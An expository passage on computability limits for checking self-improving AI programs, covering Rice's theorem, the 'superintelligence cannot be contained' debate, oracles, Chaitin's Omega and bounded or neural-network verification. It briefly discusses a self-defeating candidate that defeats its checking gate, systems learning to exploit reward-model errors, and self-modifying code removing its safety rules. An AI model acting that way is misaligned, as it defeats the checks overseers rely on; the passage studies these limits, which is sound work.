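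The forum post *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* interprets the theorem in roughly this second sense. In many thought experiments about AI, one agent reads another's source code to find out, for example, which decision theory (rule for making choices) it follows. According to the post, Rice's theorem prevents this even if the two agents are clones, and also prevents an agent from reliably working out its own decision theory. One reply objected that people can prove things about specific programs, such as one that consists only of "return 0". Another mentioned languages, including Coq, in which every program that passes an automatic check is certain to halt.

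The replies are right, because the post states the theorem correctly for an arbitrary program but then misapplies it to particular ones. Clones are an especially poor example, because an agent can compare the other agent's text with its own, symbol by symbol. If the texts match, the two programs compute the same function. This test misses programs that behave identically but have different texts, and Rice's theorem only rules out a test that misses none. The post would be right about an agent that had to judge correctly any program an opponent might write.

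In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) make a stronger argument, versions of which had circulated since at least 2016. They consider a control program that would let a program R run on input D if and only if the run will not harm humans. They show that no program can do this by reusing the construction from the proof of Rice's theorem, with a harmful action in place of the second program, so that the harm occurs only if an arbitrary computation halts.

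So far, this shows only that no method works for all programs. To reach a conclusion about superintelligent machines, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine can simulate any program and that its input, the state of the world, may contain any program. This assumption matters because questions about even a single, well-understood program can be undecidable if its inputs are unrestricted. For example, no program can decide for every Python script whether the Python interpreter will delete a file when it runs that script.

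CSER first replies that the argument proves too much, since similar reasoning would make every program unpredictable. It compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. The comparison shows why Rice's theorem does not imply that a particular program is beyond analysis. It does not fully answer Alfonseca and colleagues, who acknowledge that some programs are predictable and assume a machine that can run any program.

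In the second part of its reply, CSER addresses that assumption. It argues that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary either. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but has reasons for choosing which ones to carry out. Alfonseca and colleagues had argued that problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change require general-purpose languages and unrestricted data, which would make formal verification infeasible. Whether those problems do require them is an engineering question that computability theory cannot settle. CSER has the stronger argument, because a machine that can run any program will not necessarily run every program it encounters.

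The conclusion that containment is impossible also depends on an unusually strict definition of containment. The control program must stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one, so it has to be both sound and complete. The theorem does not rule out cutting a machine off from the outside world, where it would do no harm. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this option but object that it would lose the machine's benefits.

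The paper's own example does not require a prediction. A supervisor could let the program run and block the harmful action when the program attempts it, without stopping any harmless run. This works because the example contains a single, clearly labelled harmful instruction. Real harm is usually harder to recognise, but recognising it is a different problem from predicting whether a program halts.

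The Max Planck Society's press release on the paper says that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would cause harm. Its title, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, turns this limit on prediction into a general claim about control. Alfonseca and colleagues expect decisions about harm to have, at best, a small but positive error rate, though a control program can make all its errors on the side of caution.

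CSER overstates its case when it says that making a program unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. The Collatz loop in the delivery planner is only a few instructions long, and an engineer could write something like it by accident. Nobody has proved that the loop is unpredictable in principle, but that doesn't help a gate that has to decide today. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

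The dispute about gates depends on whether a gate may reject candidates it cannot check. If the gate must be right about any program submitted, the argument of Alfonseca and colleagues applies. If it may reject what it cannot check, it can avoid ever accepting a bad candidate, and a proposer who wants a modification accepted has to write it in a form the gate can check.

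## What data from outside the system can and cannot add

The gate V receives only the texts of p and q. If the score depends only on behaviour, these texts already determine which program is better, but no general method can work out the answer from them. Undecidability therefore does not come from a lack of data such as measurements, user feedback or records of earlier candidates. Several other well-known limits on self-improving systems do come from missing information, and fresh data weakens them.

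### Limits that fresh data weakens

A closed system receives no data, judgement or resources from outside once it has started. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, analyse the case of a language model that trains its successor on its own output. If Q is the distribution of the model's outputs and R is the successor's, the average training loss is

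H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

The entropy H(Q) does not depend on the successor. The divergence D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor R is from the old model Q, and is zero only when the two are equal. The best successor by this standard is therefore an exact copy of the old model. In practice, a successor is trained on a finite sample, so it drifts by chance. If each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of N outputs, the expected diversity (the probability that two random outputs differ) falls by a fraction 1/N each time. With N = 100, about 37% of the original diversity is left after 100 generations.

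Outside data can correct such a model. Suppose that 30% of a delivery firm's orders are urgent, but the model produces urgent orders only 10% of the time. If each generation mixes a share α of real orders with the model's own, the gap of 20 percentage points is multiplied by 1 − α. Zenil and colleagues show that the gap tends to zero if the shares of real orders add up to infinity, even when the shares themselves shrink towards zero. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap is 2 points after nine generations. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which have a finite sum, the gap is 11 points after nine generations and never falls below 10.

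*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) describes a more general closed system, in which an outside observer judges the agent but cannot send it the judgement. The agent has to learn from a substitute inside the system, such as a reward function. Schaul argues that the agent can master any capability if this feedback stays in line with the observer's judgement and if the agent has broad enough experience and enough computing resources. The first two conditions can fail for lack of information, and *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) explains in general terms why a closed loop cannot add information by itself.

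Experience with language models supports these arguments. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. Almost every new system it covers therefore bases its criticism on an external signal, such as the result of running the code.

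Schaul's claim about "any" capability needs one exception, the ability to tell for every program whether it halts. No program could ever have this capability, and no program inside the system could give correct feedback on it. Opening the system to new experience would not change this. His main example does not have this problem. An agent looks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, and earns a reward for each proof that an automatic checker verifies. This feedback is reliable because checking a finished proof is a finite task.

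### Information that is present but out of reach

The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, states that processing data cannot increase the information it contains about something else. Zenil and colleagues point out that this leaves open how much work it takes to extract the information. In their example, a list of n positions contains a single 1, and a learner who inspects b of them gains on average

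log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) · log₂(n − b) bits

about where it is. For n = 1,024, the learner has 5.5 of the 10 bits after inspecting 512 positions and all 10 after inspecting the whole list. The list contained the answer from the start, and a known amount of work is certain to find it.

The texts of p and q already determine the answer, but no program can calculate how much computation is enough to find it. If one could, a gate could do that much computation and then give the correct verdict, which Theorem 1 of Moser and colleagues rules out. More data therefore helps only if it replaces a computation that no program can carry out.

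### Fixed data and computable surroundings

Suppose the gate can consult ten million past orders and the best round for each. Any finite collection of data can go into the gate's text as a table, and the result is still a total program. Theorem 1 therefore applies, and the gate misjudges some candidate, just as a gate with a memory does. The same is true for an endless stream of data if some program can generate it.

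Fixed data can still change the gate's verdict on particular candidates. If somebody proves that the Collatz loop always ends and adds the proof to the table, the gate can accept the rewritten planner it previously had to reject. The enlarged gate judges more candidates correctly, but it still misjudges infinitely many.

The gate could instead gather data about the candidate itself, for example by sending q out with the van for a week. If a program can reproduce the traffic, the customers and everything else that affects the week's results, then the gate and its surroundings together amount to one program. Theorem 1 applies to that program whether or not anyone knows what it is, so a candidate that defeats it exists even if nobody can write that candidate down.

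Chance events in the environment do not change the conclusion if their probabilities are computable. Moser and colleagues describe an environment in which programs calculate the rewards and the probability of each observation as exact fractions. If the van meets a clear, slow or closed road at each of five junctions, there are at most 3⁵ = 243 possible histories. A program can follow them all and add up the probabilities of those in which the gate accepts the modification. A gate in such an environment is therefore equivalent to a coin-flipping gate, which cannot judge every modification reliably.

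Many researchers accept a physical version of the Church–Turing thesis, that a program can simulate any physical process as accurately as one likes, but nobody has proved it. If the thesis is false, data from the world might help a gate. Uncomputability would not be enough on its own, though, since coin tosses already produce uncomputable data.

### Random data

An endless sequence of coin tosses is uncomputable with probability one, because there are only countably many programs and each generates at most one sequence. Yet such a sequence almost certainly does not help to decide any given undecidable problem. De Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro showed in 1956 that a machine using coin flips can decide only questions that are decidable without them, if it halts with probability one and its probability of error stays below some fixed limit under 1/2. Gerald Sacks later proved that the sequences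 from which a program could decide the halting problem have total probability zero.

The proof assumes that the helpful sequences have positive probability and shows that they are then unnecessary. There are only countably many programs, so a single program G must succeed on a set of sequences with positive probability. By a theorem of measure theory, there is then a finite opening, such as 0110, after which G succeeds on at least 90% of all continuations.

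An ordinary program can now find out whether a halts on x without the coin. It runs G on all continuations of 0110 in parallel until continuations with a combined probability above 50% have produced the same answer. That answer must be right, because the continuations that produce the right answer eventually have a combined probability of at least 90%, and those that produce the wrong one never have more than 10%. The program would therefore decide the halting problem, which no program can do, so the helpful sequences must have probability zero.

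A random sample of orders provides information about what customers usually want and can be used to estimate a planner's performance statistically. These estimates have a margin of error and do not prove what the planner does on every order.

### What observed behaviour can confirm

A gate that runs a candidate observes finitely many inputs and outputs. The Rice–Shapiro theorem shows that this limits what any procedure can confirm about behaviour, even one that also reads the candidate's text. If a behavioural property is semi-decidable, then every program that has it also has a finite list of input-output pairs such that any other program with those pairs has the property too.

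The property "returns a valid round for order 27" meets this condition because a single input-output pair is enough to establish it. No finite list of pairs can establish "returns a valid round for every order", because some program produces exactly the listed rounds and runs forever on all other orders.

The main step of the proof is short. Suppose that a function f has a semi-decidable property P, but that no finite part of f has it. Take any program a and input x, and write a program t that does the following on input n:

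1. run a on x for n steps;
2. if a has halted, loop forever; otherwise compute f(n).

If program a never halts on input x, then program t computes the function f and has property P. If a halts on x after 40 steps, t can return outputs only for inputs 0 to 39, so it computes a finite part of f and lacks P. A procedure that confirmed P would therefore confirm that a runs forever on x, which no procedure can do for every program and input where this is true. A similar construction shows that a program never loses a semi-decidable property by returning outputs on more inputs.

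Even if all candidates are total, the gate's verdict on each one depends on only finitely many of its outputs, as Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield, and independently Tseitin, proved in 1959. Suppose a gate halts on every total candidate and gives the same verdict on any two with the same behaviour. Then for each total program q there is a number N such that every total program that agrees with q on inputs 0 to N receives the same verdict as q. If the gate accepts a good planner for which N is 5,000, it also accepts a planner that copies the good one up to order 5,000 and returns invalid rounds after that.

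A program's text can add information to its outputs when a gate has to confirm a property of total programs but need not always reach a verdict. Richard Friedberg found an example in 1958. Say that a total program has the property F if it always outputs 0, or if its first other output occurs at some input n and a program with a number below n gives the same outputs on inputs 0 to n. Suppose that program 1,000 has returned 0 on inputs 0 to 1,000. Either it returns 0 forever, or its first other output comes at an input above 1,000 and program 1,000 is itself the lower-numbered program that the definition requires. The program has F in both cases, so a gate can confirm it.

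Someone who saw only the zeros could not confirm that the candidate has F, because after any number of zeros a total program may produce an output that no program with a small enough number produces at that point. The gate can confirm it because it has the candidate's number, which limits how long a candidate without F can output only zeros. The property is artificial, but it shows that reading the code can confirm things about total programs that testing alone cannot.

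### Oracles and advice

An oracle is an imagined source that correctly answers every question of a kind that no program can decide. With an oracle for the halting problem, a gate could judge every pair of ordinary programs by the simple score of Moser and colleagues. The gate would write a program that runs q on input 0, halts if the output is 1 and loops forever otherwise. It would ask the oracle whether this program halts, then do the same for p, and accept q if the answer was yes for q and no for p.

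The halting oracle can also determine whether q ever sends the van down a closed road. The gate writes a program that searches q's outputs and halts if it finds a round that uses one. If the oracle answers that this program never halts, q never sends the van down a closed road. The same method works for every other Π₁ claim, such as "returns a valid round for every order within T(n) steps".

Without the deadline, the halting oracle is not enough. The gate can use it to check whether q returns a valid round for any particular order, so checking the orders one by one will find a failure if there is one. If there is none, the search never ends. The gate cannot use the oracle to determine whether the search will end, because the search itself uses the oracle, and a halting oracle works only for programs that don't use one. A stronger oracle could determine this, but other questions would remain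 undecidable even with it.

The advantage also disappears if the candidates can query the same oracle as the gate. The recursion theorem still holds for programs with an oracle, so some candidate can compute the gate's verdict on itself and do the opposite. An outside source can therefore make a perfect gate possible for programs that lack access to it, but not for all programs that have access.

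A gate could work with much less information than an oracle that answers any number of questions would supply. In complexity theory, advice is extra information that depends only on the length of the input. Suppose that exactly five of the eight three-bit programs halt. Given the number five as advice, a gate can run all eight in parallel until five have halted, at which point the other three are certain never to halt. For programs of n bits, this number takes at most n + 1 bits to write down, yet it is enough to determine which of the 2ⁿ programs halt.

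Wiedermann uses non-uniform models, in which no single program has to describe how the system develops, and obtains evolving systems more powerful than Turing machines. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* reports Wiedermann's conclusion that nobody can build such machines in practice, because the information they need is not computable. That reason is not sufficient, since coin tosses can easily produce uncomputable sequences. The greater obstacle is that nobody could recognise the right information if they received it.

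If five of the eight programs halt and a source claims that only four do, the error is exposed when the fifth one halts. If the source claims six, the gate waits forever for a sixth program to halt. It can never establish that the claim is false, because it can't distinguish an overstated number from a correct one whose last program is slow to halt.

### Chaitin's number Omega

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a number, Omega, that encodes the answers to all halting questions. Omega is the probability that a universal computer halts when coin flips determine the bits of its program. The computer's programs are strings of bits, chosen so that no program is the beginning of another. Each halting program of k bits contributes 2^(−k) to the probability, and Omega is the sum of these contributions.

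The first n bits of Omega determine which programs of up to n bits halt. Suppose Omega begins 0.1011 in binary, so its first three bits place it between 0.625 and 0.75. The gate runs all programs in parallel and adds up the contributions of those that halt. Once a one-bit program and a three-bit program have halted, the total is 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625. Any other program of at most three bits would add at least 1/8 and bring the total to 0.75 or more, which is above Omega, so no other program of at most three bits can halt.

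For programs of up to 10,000 bits, the gate would need 10,000 bits of Omega, or 1,250 bytes, which is easy to store and transmit. But no program can compute the first n bits of Omega for every n, and Chaitin showed that any program that outputs them must be about n bits long. Using the bits is also slow, because the time the gate must wait grows faster than any computable function of n. As with the number of halting programs, the gate would eventually detect a value that is too low, but one that is too high could make it wait forever.

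Omega passes every computable test of randomness, so its bits look like the results of coin flips. But 20 real coin flips have only a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of matching its first 20 bits, and a gate that received the right bits this way could not verify that they were right.

### Evolution with an oracle

Chaitin also studied how an oracle would help a process that improves programs step by step. In his model of evolving software, each organism is a program that outputs a whole number and halts, and its fitness is that number. A random mutation is a program that takes the current organism as input and returns a new one. The new organism replaces the old if it outputs a larger number. Since the mutation or the new organism may run forever, the model needs an oracle to reject those that do.

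Chaitin measured progress against BB(N), the largest number that any halting program of up to N bits outputs. This function grows faster than every computable function. Up to constant factors, he compared the number of mutations needed to reach it:

| How the mutations arise | Mutations needed to reach BB(N) | For N = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| in the best possible order | N | 20 |
| at random, with each improvement kept | between N² and N³ | between 400 and 8,000 |
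| at random, starting afresh each time | 2^N | 1,048,576 |

Progress can be so fast because organisms can use the bits of Omega. An organism can contain an estimate of Omega and run programs in parallel, adding up the probabilities of those that halt, until the total reaches the estimate. If the estimate is below Omega, the organism halts and can output a number larger than any those programs produced. If the estimate is too high, the organism never halts.

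Suppose again that Omega begins 0.1011. Starting from 0, a mutation that adds 1/2 to the estimate succeeds. Adding 1/4 would then raise it to 0.75, which is too high, so the oracle rejects it. Adding 1/8 succeeds, and so does adding 1/16. With yes as 1 and no as 0, the four verdicts are the first four bits of Omega, 1011. Random mutation needs more attempts because it produces such steps in no particular order.

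The information that drives this evolution therefore comes from the judge. A sound gate that is an ordinary program could not sustain the same rate. If it could, another program could simulate N³ mutations for every possible sequence of coin flips, run the resulting organisms, which all halt because the gate is sound, and return the largest output. That program would compute a function that grows at least as fast as BB(N), which no computable function does. Chaitin's growth rates apply to evolution with an oracle, so they are no evidence that software with an ordinary test suite could improve as quickly.

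### Verdicts that converge

A gate must halt with one verdict, but a procedure that may revise its verdict can do more. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold independently studied such procedures in 1965. The procedure issues a guess at every step and succeeds if its guesses change only finitely often and end on the right answer. It does not have to indicate when it has made its last change.

The provisional verdict on the simple score, which changes at most twice, is an example. Three situations can arise when p and q run in parallel on input 0:

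| Seen so far | Current guess | Can the guess change? |
|---|---|---|
| neither program has returned 1 | no improvement | yes, if q returns 1 |
| q has returned 1, but p has not | improvement | yes, if p returns 1 |
| p has returned 1 | no improvement | no |

The last guess is always right, and an observer can sometimes tell that a guess is the last, for instance once p has returned 1 or both programs have halted. But suppose q returns 1 immediately and p runs forever. The guess is right from the start and never changes, but after watching both programs for a million steps, an observer still cannot rule out that p will return 1 on the next step. No program can compute, for every pair, how long to wait before treating the guess as final.

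Joseph Shoenfield had shown in 1959 that converging guesses can answer exactly the questions that an ordinary program with a halting oracle can decide. They can therefore take the place of the oracle if nobody needs to know when the answer is final. They also have the same limits. Suppose that a procedure G issues guesses about whether a program returns a valid round for every order. By the recursion theorem, there is a planner q that does the following on order n:

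1. compute G's guesses about q at steps n, n + 1, n + 2 and so on, until one of them is "no";
2. return a valid round.

If G settles on "yes" at step 500, q never returns a round for order 500 or any later order, so G is wrong. If G settles on "no", q always gets past its first step and returns a valid round for every order, so G is wrong again. Otherwise, G keeps changing its guess forever. By Shoenfield's result, this argument also proves that a halting oracle cannot decide whether an arbitrary planner is right on every order.

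Convergence is a weak guarantee for a firm that has to choose a planner. The firm can put q into service while the guess is favourable and withdraw it if the guess changes, but q may cause damage before then. The protection offered by monitoring with rollback depends on how harmful and how reversible the mistakes are, which the convergence theorem does not cover.

### People and other outside judges

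Moser and colleagues draw a design lesson from the exemption of gates that consult a person, and recommend basing some decisions on judgement from outside the loop. But a gate can be exempt from the theorem and still lack the ability that the theorem rules out for programs. If some program would give the same verdicts as the person, Theorem 1 applies to the gate and the person together, even if nobody could ever write that program. If no program would, the person might still be wrong about many candidates, since uncomputable verdicts can be as uninformative as coin flips.

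The exemption makes little difference for the delivery planner. A mathematician who examines the Collatz loop cannot say today whether it always ends, though they may solve the problem one day. An automatic gate could also decline to accept the planner because the question is open. The mathematician may find a proof that the gate's search would miss, which is an advantage with particular candidates but not a method that works for all of them.

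People can also supply the definition of "better", including the weight of each task and whether a late delivery is worse than a long round. Zenil and colleagues observe that self-play in chess or Go works because the rules and the winning condition stay fixed while the player changes. They expect open-ended improvement to be harder, since the system may also have to improve how it evaluates results. An outside judge can hold such a system to criteria other than its own.

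This benefit weakens when the system stores a person's judgements for later use. Schaul notes that human preferences are by definition aligned with what people want, but that a system that keeps asking for them is no longer closed. Training a reward model on recorded preferences makes the system closed again, but the system can learn to exploit the model's errors, and the model is less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. In terms of computability, the recorded preferences are fixed data and the gate is again an ordinary program.

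Zhang and colleagues consider a system that uses rewards from outside to choose between modifications. They argue that this avoids the undecidability of improvement but leaves the system dependent on an external judge. To become fully autonomous, the system has to take over the judge's task, and the undecidability returns. They are right about the dependence, but the external reward avoids the problem only by replacing it with an easier one. The reward measures how well a modification has performed, whereas the undecidable problem is to determine how it will perform on every input.

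Suppose that q has returned a good round for each of its first 10,000 orders. Let r be a planner that behaves exactly like q on those orders and returns an invalid round for every later one. The two have earned the same rewards and left the same record. A judge who sees only the record must give both the same verdict, however perceptive the judge and however accurate the rewards. If q continues to perform well, that verdict is wrong about one of them.

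Keeping the judge outside the system also protects the criterion from being rewritten. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their model of programs that can rewrite all of their own source code, some sequence of modifications can remove any safety rule stored in that code. They conclude that a rule which must always hold needs an enforcement mechanism that the program cannot alter. Such a mechanism does not help the judge tell q from r. For that, the judge needs a further fact, such as a reason to expect that later orders will resemble earlier ones, or something in the text of q that rules out a change of behaviour at order 10,001.

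## Narrowing the question until it can be decided

No gate can judge every pair of programs correctly, but an engineer may not need one that does. With suitable restrictions on the score, the candidates or the required verdicts, a gate can judge without error. However, it then misses some improvements or takes too long to be practical.

### Limits on time and on the number of candidates

Moser and colleagues restore the guarantees in their Theorem 3 by adding a deadline to their simple score. The bounded score J_T(p) is 1 if p returns 1 on input 0 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. The user also chooses the number B of candidates to examine and a limit T_E on the steps that the proposer may take to produce each one. The searcher then works as follows:

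1. Run p on input 0 for at most T steps to find J_T(p).
2. Run the proposer for at most T_E steps to get the next candidate, and skip this candidate if it does not arrive in time.
3. Run the candidate on input 0 for at most T steps, and return it if its bounded score is higher than p's.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until B attempts have failed, then report that there is no improvement.

With T = 1,000,000, T_E = 10,000 and B = 100, the searcher simulates at most 1,000,000 + 100 × 1,010,000 = 102 million steps. Everything it returns improves the bounded score, and it returns something whenever the first 100 candidates include an improvement that arrives in time. The limit T_E is necessary because the proposer's own code might run forever. The same method works for a score that counts successes on 50 trial orders, with a deadline for each order.

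The self-defeating candidate no longer works. Like the one built for the gate with the 1,000-step limit, it runs out of time, because it has to run the whole searcher, which would have to simulate it to the end. It scores 0, so the searcher is right to pass over it. A candidate that predicts the verdict by some quicker method does not work either, because if it returns 1 in time, its bounded score really is 1. Rice's theorem also does not apply, because J_T depends on speed and so is not behavioural.

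Moser and colleagues add that the three limits can be any total computable functions of p and the proposer's text, so longer programs can have later deadlines. The searcher only has to be able to calculate each limit before starting.

The guarantee covers only the bounded score. If p returns 1 after 1,000,001 steps and q returns 1 after ten, the searcher accepts q as an improvement, although both have a true score of 1. With several tasks, it may accept a candidate with a lower true score, and such losses can build up over many rounds.

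### Tasks that involve interaction

A planner that reacts to traffic has no single output to check. Moser and colleagues extend the theorem to such tasks in their Proposition 3, which requires a fixed number of rounds and several other conditions. The agent must choose from finitely many actions and receive one of finitely many observations. Each choice must have its own time limit, with a default action if the agent exceeds it. Every probability and reward must be a computable exact fraction, as in the example of the van and the five junctions. The gate had to follow only 243 possible histories in that example, but with 40 junctions there would be about 1.2 × 10^19.

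Unless rewards are given as exact fractions, the comparison can be undecidable even when there is only one round. Let p earn a reward of 0. Let q earn 2^(−n) if some program a halts after exactly n steps, and 0 if a never halts. A program can calculate q's reward to any desired accuracy. To get within 2^(−20), for example, it runs a for 20 steps and answers 0 if a is still running. But q earns more than p exactly when a halts, so a gate that could always determine whether q's reward is higher would decide the halting problem.

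Moser and colleagues suggest accepting q only when the approximations establish that it outscores p by a minimum gap. If the gate calculates scores of 0.612 for q and 0.605 for p, each accurate to 0.001, the true gap is at least 0.005. A gate that requires a gap of 0.005 can accept q, but it will reject smaller improvements.

### Finite memory and the cost of checking everything

Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem is decidable for them in principle. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that a machine with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states. With no new input, a machine that returns to an earlier state repeats itself forever. If a machine with 20 bits is still running after 1,048,576 steps, it must have repeated a state and will never halt.

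Melo and colleagues write that establishing a property of a finite computer requires a much larger computer. For halting, this is true of time but not of memory. A checker can run two copies of the machine, one at twice the speed of the other, and conclude that the machine loops if the copies are ever in the same state after the start. This takes little more than twice the machine's memory. Even that much extra memory is enough to rule out a self-defeating candidate, which would have to fit a gate larger than itself into its own memory.

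Time is a more serious obstacle. Suppose p and q are functions of a single 64-bit input, and the gate must check whether they always return the same output. There are 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, possible inputs, and checking them all at a billion per second takes about 585 years. With a 32-bit input the check takes 4.3 seconds, and with two 64-bit inputs it takes about 10^22 years. Melo and colleagues give 2^80 steps as an example of a tractable limit, but one computer running a billion steps per second would need 38 million years to complete them.

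Symbolic methods can sometimes avoid testing each input separately by reasoning about many inputs at once. Suppose p returns x + x and q shifts the bits of x one place to the left. When p adds x to itself, the two bits at each position are equal, so they sum to 0 or 2. The digit written there is therefore the carry from the position on the right, and the carry passed to the left is the bit of x itself. So every bit moves one place to the left, as in q. This argument needs only four cases, one for each combination of bit and incoming carry, and it applies at all 64 positions.

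Automatic tools turn the question "is there an input on which p and q differ?" into a logical formula and search for a solution, excluding whole groups of inputs at each step. They can finish in a fraction of a second on an example like this one, but they can fail badly on others. Suppose that q always returns 0 and p returns 1 only if a cryptographic hash of x (a scrambled summary that is hard to reverse) equals a given value. Finding a difference then means reversing the hash, and for a well-designed hash nobody knows a method much better than trying the inputs.

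### Languages in which every program halts

A designer can also choose a language whose programs always halt, instead of limiting the time. For example, the language might allow only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin. The rewritten planner with the Collatz loop is not a legal program in such a language. The simple score needs no deadline for legal candidates, because the gate can run p and q on input 0 until they halt and compare the results.

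No program in the language can be a self-defeating candidate, because it would have to run this gate. The gate can run any program in the language, and no program in the language can do that. Suppose that I(a, n) were a program in the language that returned the output of program a on input n. Then D(n) = I(n, n) + 1 would also be in the language and have some number d. On input d, D would return I(d, d) + 1, which is impossible because I(d, d) is D's own output on d.

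Whether a program is right on every input is still undecidable in such a language, as it is for total programs in general. This follows from the same construction, using a planner that returns an invalid round for order n only if some program a has halted within n steps.

Removing all loops does not make the question decidable if whole numbers can be of any size. Suppose each order carries three whole numbers x, y and z, and the planner returns an invalid round only when x³ + y³ + z³ = 42. Nobody knew whether this could happen until 2019, when Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found a solution with 17-digit numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. So no gate can decide, for every planner of this kind, whether it is always right.

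The restriction also makes some programs impossible to write and others much longer. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some functions have far shorter programs in a general-purpose language than in a language where every program halts. The difference in length can exceed any computable bound chosen in advance.

### Small changes to a known program

Most modifications change a few lines of a program that people already trust, but even a small change can raise an undecidable question. Let p run another program, a, for 100 steps on every order and return an invalid round only if a has halted by then. Let q be the same as p, but with "100" replaced by the order number n. If a does not halt within 100 steps, p is right on every order, but q is right on every order only if a never halts. A gate that could judge this edit correctly for every a would decide the halting problem.

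A fixed program p has only finitely many edits of, say, ten characters or fewer, so judging them is formally decidable, even if nobody knows the right verdicts.

Small changes help in practice, because much of the difficulty often lies in code that p and q share. Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman used this in a method they called regression verification. Suppose both planners call a function d for travel times, and d contains the Collatz loop. The old planner calculates d(depot, A) + d(A, B), and the new one adds the same terms in reverse order. The checker replaces d with an unknown function and assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs. The sums are then equal whatever d is, so the checker can show that p and q return the same result whenever both finish, without settling the Collatz problem.

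If the new planner uses d(B, A) instead of d(A, B), the checker can no longer confirm that the results are equal. They may be equal, if every road takes the same time in both directions, but somebody has to give the checker that fact. The method suits a rewrite that should change only the program's speed.

A bug fix is supposed to change the outputs, so the gate needs a different comparison. Ali Mili and colleagues call q more correct than p, relative to a specification, if q is right on every input on which p is right and on at least one more. Suppose p is right on orders 1 to 6. A candidate that is right on orders 1 to 7 is more correct, but one that is right on orders 2 to 9 is not, because it fails on order 1. This is the cautious rule for chess and poker applied to individual inputs, and in a general-purpose language it is just as undecidable as total correctness. The comparison is still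 useful because a checker may be able to show that a fix breaks nothing that worked before, without proving that the rest of the program is right.

### Checks that can answer "I don't know"

A gate can handle any edit to a program in any language if it does not have to recognise every improvement. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) studies three-way testers, which answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and whose "yes" and "no" answers are always correct. A gate that uses such a tester is sound if it rejects every edit for which the answer is "I don't know".

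Type systems work this way. A type checker might require a function to return a number, and reject one that returns a number if x² ≥ 0 and text otherwise. The second case never arises for ordinary numbers, so the function is harmless, but the checker does not determine this. The Linux kernel applies a similar check to eBPF programs, which are small programs that users ask to run inside it. Until 2019, its checker rejected every program that still contained a loop. It now accepts loops that it can follow to the end within one million instructions.

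The proposer can often satisfy such a check with little extra work. If the planner does not use the result of its Collatz loop, an engineer can make the loop stop after 10,000 steps. The new version plans the same rounds as the old one whenever the old one returned any, and a checker can verify that the loop ends without resolving the open question in number theory.

### Neural networks

A feedforward neural network has no loops, so it always halts. Many such networks consist of weighted sums and units called ReLUs, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A typical check tests whether any input in a given region produces an output in a forbidden region. The same check can compare two networks, p and q, if they are combined into one network that outputs the difference between their results. It then tests whether any input in the region makes them differ by more than 0.1.

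For exact arithmetic, this problem is NP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but every known general method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. Katz and colleagues claimed the result in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange proved it in 2021, according to *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026).

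The proof that the problem is in NP also provides a way to solve it. On any input, each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, returning 0. For all inputs that share the same pattern of on and off units, the network is a single linear function, which a program can check quickly. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) returns the absolute value of x. Suppose we want to know whether its output can reach 3 when x is between −2 and 2. If only the first unit is on, the output is x, and if only the second is on, it is −x. Both are at most 2 in this range. The units both count as on only at x = 0, where the output is 0, and they are never both off. So the output never reaches 3 on any of the infinitely many inputs in the range. Two units have four possible patterns, but 300 units have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90.

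A faster method calculates a range for each unit separately. In the same example, each ReLU lies between 0 and 2, so their sum lies between 0 and 4. The method cannot rule out an output of 3 because it ignores that the two units are never large together. Splitting the inputs at x = 0 solves the problem, because one unit is then 0 in each half. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that complete checkers need such splitting, which takes exponential time in the worst case, while faster incomplete checkers fail to prove some true properties.

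Real networks use rounded numbers, and a result proved for exact arithmetic may not hold after rounding. Alsmann and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-complete at a fixed precision. An earlier result had suggested that rounding made the problem harder, but they attribute the added difficulty to a richer language for stating properties, which can refer to individual bits. In practice, networks with more than a few million neurons are still hard to verify, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

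Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to check when their input can have any length. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved that it is EXPSPACE-complete to decide whether a fixed-precision transformer accepts any text at all, or whether two such transformers accept exactly the same texts. Both questions are decidable, but in the worst case they require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. Unlike the difficulty of NP-complete problems, this memory requirement does not depend on an unproved assumption. The questions are this hard because a small transformer can describe a set of texts so complicated that the smallest equivalent finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, can be doubly exponentially larger.

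Decidability depends on the precise model. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) shows that, for certain idealised classes of transformers, it is undecidable whether a transformer accepts at least one input. The problem becomes decidable if input length is limited, and it is also decidable for a class of transformers with fixed-width arithmetic and repeating position codes.

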